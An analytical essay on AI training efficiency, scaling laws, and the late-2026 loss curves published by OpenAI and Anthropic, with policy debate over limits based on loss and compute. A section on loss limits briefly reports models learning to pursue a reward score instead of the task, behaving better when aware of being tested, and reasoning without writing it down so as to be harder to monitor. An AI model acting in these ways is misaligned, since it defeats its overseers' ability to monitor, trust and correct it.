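An energy-based transformer assigns a single number, the energy, to a context and a candidate continuation, which is low when the two match well. To make a prediction, the model starts from a random guess at the continuation and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers the energy. It can take more steps on harder predictions.

Alexi Gladstone and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models improved at a rate up to 35% higher than a standard transformer's. If this held for the compute exponent, the multiplier would more than double with every tenfold increase in compute, a far bigger effect than any in the experiments on looping or growth. But the largest models tested had only about 800 million parameters. Each training step also takes several times as much compute as a transformer's, because training has to work back through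 the model's own sequence of adjustments. Since these models start out less efficient than transformers, the case for them depends on their faster improvement continuing well beyond the tested range.

Other designs keep learning after training. In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues proposed test-time training layers, whose state is a small model that the network updates by gradient descent as it reads. Networks with these layers, tested at up to 1.3 billion parameters, kept improving their predictions on texts longer than 16,000 tokens, where Mamba stopped improving. Google's Nested Learning (2025) treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, some changing with nearly every token and others rarely. Its test model, Hope, had a similar number of parameters.

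Neither project shows a higher compute exponent. An ordinary scaling law might also miss much of the benefit, because it measures a model whose parameters no longer change. A system that learned a new job from a week of experience could be very valuable even if its pretraining curve matched a transformer's.

### A new principle or fewer obstacles

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, thinks present methods lack something basic. In a 2025 interview, he said current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field is now returning to research "with big computers".

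Sutton objects that language models imitate what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that they stop learning once deployed. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, wants models to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, by predicting abstract features of what comes next instead of every detail. These are arguments for three quite different research programs, and the failure of one would be weak evidence about the others.

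In *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026), the newsletter TheSequence instead expects the next breakthroughs to come from "the learning loop around the Transformer—not from replacing it". Leading models still contain a transformer. Improvements in training recipes partly support this view, since many modest changes have multiplied into large gains, but they don't rule out a better principle.

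Millidge's account of architecture research brings the two positions closer together. In this view, the research mainly aims to remove whatever would stop a model from benefiting from more scale, and a lower loss in small tests is often a side effect. Attention removed two such obstacles, the fixed-size state and the fading of the training signal as it passed back through long texts. The residual stream let developers train much deeper networks. Normalizing the values that attention compares does little for small models but prevents instability in large ones.

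Millidge adds that obstacles are usually inefficiencies that start small and compound as models grow, and are rarely hard limits. If so, removing one would make the loss curve steeper over the range where it matters, until another obstacle became more important. This fits the results for the boundary operator, whose benefit grew as networks got deeper. When the team scaled only the width, the operator gave a constant saving. So a developer could reach higher exponents through a series of fixes, without a new theory of learning, though each improvement in slope might be temporary.

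### How little text people need

The strongest reason to expect a better way of learning is that people learn from so few words. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13. Microsoft trained the base model of MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, more than 200,000 times as many words. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained improved data efficiency by a factor of 3.75, a small fraction of this gap.

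Children also learn from more than words. LeCun estimates that about 10¹⁵ bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years, compared with about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text for a large language model in 2024. Much of this visual data is repetitive, and the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. Children born blind still learn to speak, so vision can't explain most of the difference in language learning. But touch, hearing and the ability to act and observe the results also supply information that web pages lack.

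Evolution also contributes to human learning. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes, which is far too little to store what an adult knows. But it could specify a good learning method, useful initial wiring and a sense of what deserves attention. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain our skill at seeing and moving, but points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. I find this persuasive evidence that a more data-efficient learning method exists, though general abilities that evolved for other purposes may explain much of this speed.

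The comparison with people is weaker evidence about compute. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match the human brain, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Over 30 years that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the 96-billion-parameter model in our earlier example used for training. The largest known pretraining runs used about 500 times more, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Mohri and colleagues, but that gap is much smaller than the one in text. People may learn from few words partly because their brains do a great deal of computation for each one.

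It also does not follow that models should learn in the order people do. Millidge rejects the idea that a model must master easy text before hard text. A good model often predicts difficult mathematics better than a random blog post, because a blogger's digressions and word choices do not follow from the subject the way a proof does.

### What a convincing test needs

A steeper curve is hard to demonstrate because its effect on loss is small. Suppose the exponent is 0.2, the reducible loss is 0.5 nats and the new design's multiplier grows by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. Its advantage in loss then grows by only about 0.01 nats each time. When Chen, Vegesna and colleagues gave the boundary-operator model the ordinary transformer's settings, its loss rose by 0.008 nats at one size, and the improvement in slope disappeared. A badly tuned baseline could just as easily create a false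 improvement.

The *ArchSpace* project sets out a suitable procedure for comparing two designs. Both use the same training text, tokenizer and test text. Researchers train each design at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, with several model sizes at each budget. In the most thorough version, they also tune the learning rate and batch size for every model size. They fit a scaling law to the best results, then train models with 1 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens to see whether the advantage lasts.

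As with optimizers, researchers should compare models only after the learning rate has finished falling. Fitted laws can't fully replace tuning. Wang and colleagues fitted laws that predicted the loss of larger runs to within 0.5%, but the learning rates recommended by those laws differed from the best measured ones by an average of 35% for one design and 23% for the other.

Finding good settings for a billion-parameter design took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, eleven times as much as a single run with the chosen settings. *ArchSpace* therefore lets researchers reuse the baseline's settings when a new design is similar to it. This is a sensible way to save compute when screening ideas, but it could hide the kind of improvement that Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found.

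In addition to completing the procedure's first stage, researchers should freeze the fitted law and test it on a run at least ten times larger than any used to fit it. They should also report training time on real chips, because a design that uses fewer operations can still take longer to train.

The growth experiments meet most of these conditions. Each design had its own settings, the scaling law predicted the result of a run eight times larger, and the advantage also grew when the team measured it in training time. But the larger run used about 400,000 times less compute than the largest known pretraining runs. The next useful result would be a matched pair of models at 10²³ FLOP or more.

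## The loss curves published in late 2026

Leading closed labs rarely publish their models' final pretraining loss, which measures how well the models predict text. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released this figure for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and on December 4 Anthropic published a similar series. In both series, loss fell faster in 2026 than before. Neither company gave the training compute for each point, so the curves alone can't show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better training methods.

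### From 0.99 to 0.73

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from the same month. A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct token a probability of 40% on average (geometric mean), and a loss of 0.761 means 47%.

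Most of the fall in loss is recent. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but the loss of OpenAI's models did not start to fall again until GPT-5.3.

虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) describes how Pachocki links several levels of loss to what models could do. Models with a loss below 0.8 showed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in staff chat threads. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not predict what they will be. He thinks a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining itself could come as soon as 2027.

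A loss of 0.693 equals one bit per token, or an average probability of 50%, but there is no known reason for new abilities to appear at that point. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI also improved its reinforcement learning over the same years, so a model with a loss of 0.76 and the training methods of 2023 might not have solved the same problems. The levels describe one company's models after the fact, so they are weak evidence for a forecast about the next level.

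### A sevenfold change in slope

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take a developer about two and a half months at the faster rate and almost a year and a half at the slower one.

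The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend. Much of the early slope comes from the single drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Loss fell by only about 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3, which was released two years later. The period after the break covers less than a year and only a few models.

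### Could the break be an artifact?

Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports two reasons for caution: OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The newer tokenizer could explain part of the flat stretch. If it cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is equivalent to about 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens, and the chart doesn't show a real improvement of 0.05. Correcting for this would make the earlier decline steeper and the break less sharp.

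A change of tokenizer would not explain the fall from 0.904 to 0.761 in 2026. To produce the whole drop, the new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 19% more tokens. OpenAI would have little reason to choose a tokenizer like that, because it would make models more expensive to run.

The small test set is a more serious concern. Newer models may have trained on more code, or on code that resembles OpenAI's, and would then improve more on this sample than on other text. Magic's comparison with open models had the same weakness. An unusually easy or hard sample is less of a concern, because it would affect every model. The results on other benchmarks show that the progress was real, but not that it was seven times faster.

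### More compute, old ideas and new help

The fall in loss corresponds to an increase in effective compute, but the size of that increase depends on the irreducible loss of this code and the scaling exponent, neither of which OpenAI has published. The table shows the increase needed to get from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 for different assumed values of both. The exponents come from experiments on other text, and the values for irreducible loss are guesses.

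| Irreducible loss | Exponent of 0.154 | Exponent of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6× | 15× |
| 0.5 | 17× | 79× |
| 0.6 | 62× | 580× |

All of these could be ordinary progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 870-fold over the two and a half years between the two models. An irreducible loss higher than those in the table could require more than that. But for any value in the table, the unusual part is how long OpenAI's loss stayed flat.

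This fits the explanation that gw (2026) calls the null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied its accumulated research, and then used computing capacity that it previously couldn't put into pretraining. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another full run of three to four months.

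More chips also became available at about the right time. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had forecast that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when AI companies would get their first one-gigawatt data centers, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The timing supports a role for compute but doesn't show how large that role was.

A backlog of research and unused chips should eventually run out. There was no obvious sign of that by November 2026, when the unreleased model's loss was 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. Most of the decline came after GPT-5.5, whose loss was close to GPT-4.5's. Old ideas applied all at once would have produced one large drop, so gw's explanation also depends on the successive increases in scale.

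AI help doesn't explain well why the acceleration began when it did. A model released in early 2026 relied largely on research from 2025 or before, and in March OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that would take a person a few hours. AI help may explain more of what followed. According to 虎嗅网, one researcher working on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining said a key insight came from a discussion with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another researcher's algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change.

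These are anecdotes. Even Pachocki said in a December interview that AI was not yet producing top-level ideas or driving a research program, though it did help researchers turn ideas into something that works (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

Better data is the hardest explanation to test. It produced most of the measured efficiency gain in small models between 2019 and 2025, and could have done the same here. The training mix may instead have contained more code, which would lower loss on OpenAI's sample with little benefit elsewhere. Measuring loss on several kinds of text would help distinguish the two. On present evidence, the best explanation for the break is delayed research combined with a return to larger runs, with AI help becoming more important later in the year.

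### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses fell more steadily. 机器之心 gives the values from Kaplan's post, together with scores on AECI, the company's internal capability index.

| Claude model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
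| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss values are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and only roughly.

From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 0.250 in April 2026, to Anthropic's unreleased November model, it fell by 0.043 a year, 2.4 times as fast. Only about half of this later decline appears in released models. METR excluded OpenAI's unreleased model from its fit, so a fair comparison would also exclude Anthropic's. The acceleration would then be smaller. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but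 less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

According to the post, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for training. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far less and that outsiders tend to overestimate the amount. The largest known pretraining runs used about five times that upper bound, according to a figure cited by Mohri and colleagues.

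Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. This is plausible. If Claude 3 Opus used 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, a figure Anthropic has not confirmed, then a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would have used less than ten times as much compute. Threefold yearly gains in efficiency would multiply efficiency by about 16 over two and a half years. If Claude 3 Opus used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, compute could account for a larger share of the growth. Anthropic has the data to settle this but has published only an upper bound.

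The disclosure also affects outside estimates of efficiency. An analyst who overestimates a model's training compute will give scale too much credit for the model's ability and the training recipe too little. If outsiders made that mistake with recent Claude models, benchmark-based efficiency estimates that include those models are too low.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL, and much of this compute is not counted in the training compute of any one finished model.

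### Equal loss, unequal ability

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ considerably in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan used this pair and several others, which 机器之心 reproduces.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
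| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

RL and longer thinking explain most of the rise in score from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss but scored 130 and 140.5.

Loss still matters when the later training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answered without a long chain of thought, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher. If that ratio had held from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the 0.141 fall in loss would have added about 50 points, but the actual gain was 27. One pair of models is too few to establish a reliable ratio, but the gap suggests either that a given drop in loss adds fewer points at higher levels of ability, or that some of the recent fall is specific to OpenAI's code.

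METR's staff were puzzled that capability scores did not also start rising faster in early 2026, either on the ECI or on METR's own index, the MCI. The scores should have done so if lower loss makes models more capable. In a METR research note of December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose an explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. They suggest that a model's score depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how effectively it uses many tokens to work through a problem. OpenAI mainly improved the use of many tokens in some periods and prediction in others. Models can write as many tokens as they need on both indices, so either kind of progress raises their scores.

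The note presents this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The pairs in the table fit the hypothesis well. In the 11 months between the releases of GPT-4o and o3, AECI rose 24 points a year with almost no change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose about 17 points a year while loss fell sharply. If the hypothesis is right, the source of capability progress changed, and METR's sevenfold acceleration describes pretraining, so forecasters should not apply it to AI progress as a whole.

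The capability trends also differ between companies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration of the best ECI score to April 2024. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Anthropic may have started large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did. That would weaken the case that AI help caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, because OpenAI had a similar acceleration before coding agents could contribute much.

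### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the curve to support a policy in which developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Loss is useful for this purpose because it reflects a broad range of abilities, saturates more slowly than most benchmarks, and is available before RL begins. It could therefore provide a warning before anyone has tested for a dangerous ability.

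*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four caveats to the proposal: losses are hard to compare across labs, they are far removed from the tests developers act on, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the first problem fairly easily with a shared test set.

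Kaplan raises three objections. The pairs above illustrate the first, since a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Developers could also make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model. They might change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or switch to a method such as text diffusion that does not minimize ordinary next-token loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it would assign zero probability to tokens with that letter. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a developer had a legitimate reason for using a new tokenizer or objective.

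Kaplan considers a capability index harder to game than pretraining loss, because customers pay for capability. A developer who wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, whereas a high pretraining loss would do the developer almost no harm.

The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards heavier RL on smaller base models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended task. Kaplan supports the objection with results from an automated audit of four models that went through the later stages of training together. Scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Claude Fable 5.2.

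That evidence is suggestive at best. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could have improved its behavior during the audit. Mowshowitz shares the concern about RL but thinks Kaplan takes these scores too literally. However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors would improve too.

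A loss limit would also let developers keep improving their training methods. If a lab stayed at a fixed loss for a year while its available compute grew fourfold and its efficiency threefold, it could increase effective compute 12-fold as soon as the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. They favor the proposal on balance, although they think today's base models may already be good enough for further RL to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

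Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after RL, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the labs would examine unreleased models, and each lab would wait before using a new model for capabilities research. This plan covers more of what makes models capable than a loss limit does, but negotiators would have to agree on several numbers instead of one.

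### Why a compute limit loosens

Kaplan and Pachocki agree that loss is more informative than training compute, the measure current law relies on. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act classify a model as a frontier model when its training compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP, and they impose duties on its developer. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year, because developers get more capability from each operation. If efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in t years will be equivalent to a run of 10²⁶ × g^t FLOP today. To hold effective compute constant, lawmakers would need to divide the threshold by g^t. The table shows the result after three years.

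| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁶ FLOP would be worth today | Threshold needed to allow no more than today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The first row uses the 13-month doubling time that Gundlach and colleagues originally estimated for training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This kind of estimate is the most relevant to a strict cap, since a developer that can't enlarge its runs loses the gains that depend on greater scale. But this one comes from far smaller runs than those the laws cover.

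Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. That cut would offset about two years of progress if compute efficiency improves threefold a year, or 15 months if it improves sixfold. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limits on its internal research. Rules that count only the final run would also leave out the compute used to generate its training text.

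### The missing measurements

Raschka asks for OpenAI's chart to show training FLOP instead of the date on the horizontal axis, which would be the most useful single addition. If the models fell on one smooth curve, that would suggest the improvement came from scale, while a newer model well below the curve would suggest a better training recipe.

Measuring the separate contributions of compute and the training recipe also requires a scaling law for at least one recipe on the same test text. For example, if that law has an irreducible loss of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.154, the fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is equivalent to a 17-fold increase in compute. Astra's recipe would then account for a factor of 3.4 if Astra used five times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, and for none of the improvement if it used 17 times as much.

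OpenAI could test this directly by training models with the older recipe at several sizes and extrapolating to Astra's compute. In the fivefold case, the older recipe should reach a loss of about 0.815, and better methods would account for the remaining drop to 0.761. Also training a model with the new recipe at GPT-4o's scale would show whether the new recipe's advantage grows with compute. Changing only the training text would then measure how much of that advantage comes from data.

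To rule out an artifact, both companies would need to report bits per byte on several kinds of text, including text written after training ended, and the size of each sample. They would also need to list RL compute separately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a company allocates its compute. This would show how much goes into developing more capable models, but separating efficiency from scale requires a compute figure for each model.

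Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle. When Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, it said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Both companies have promised to admit independent evaluators, who could examine the compute records and the results of such tests without publishing the recipes.
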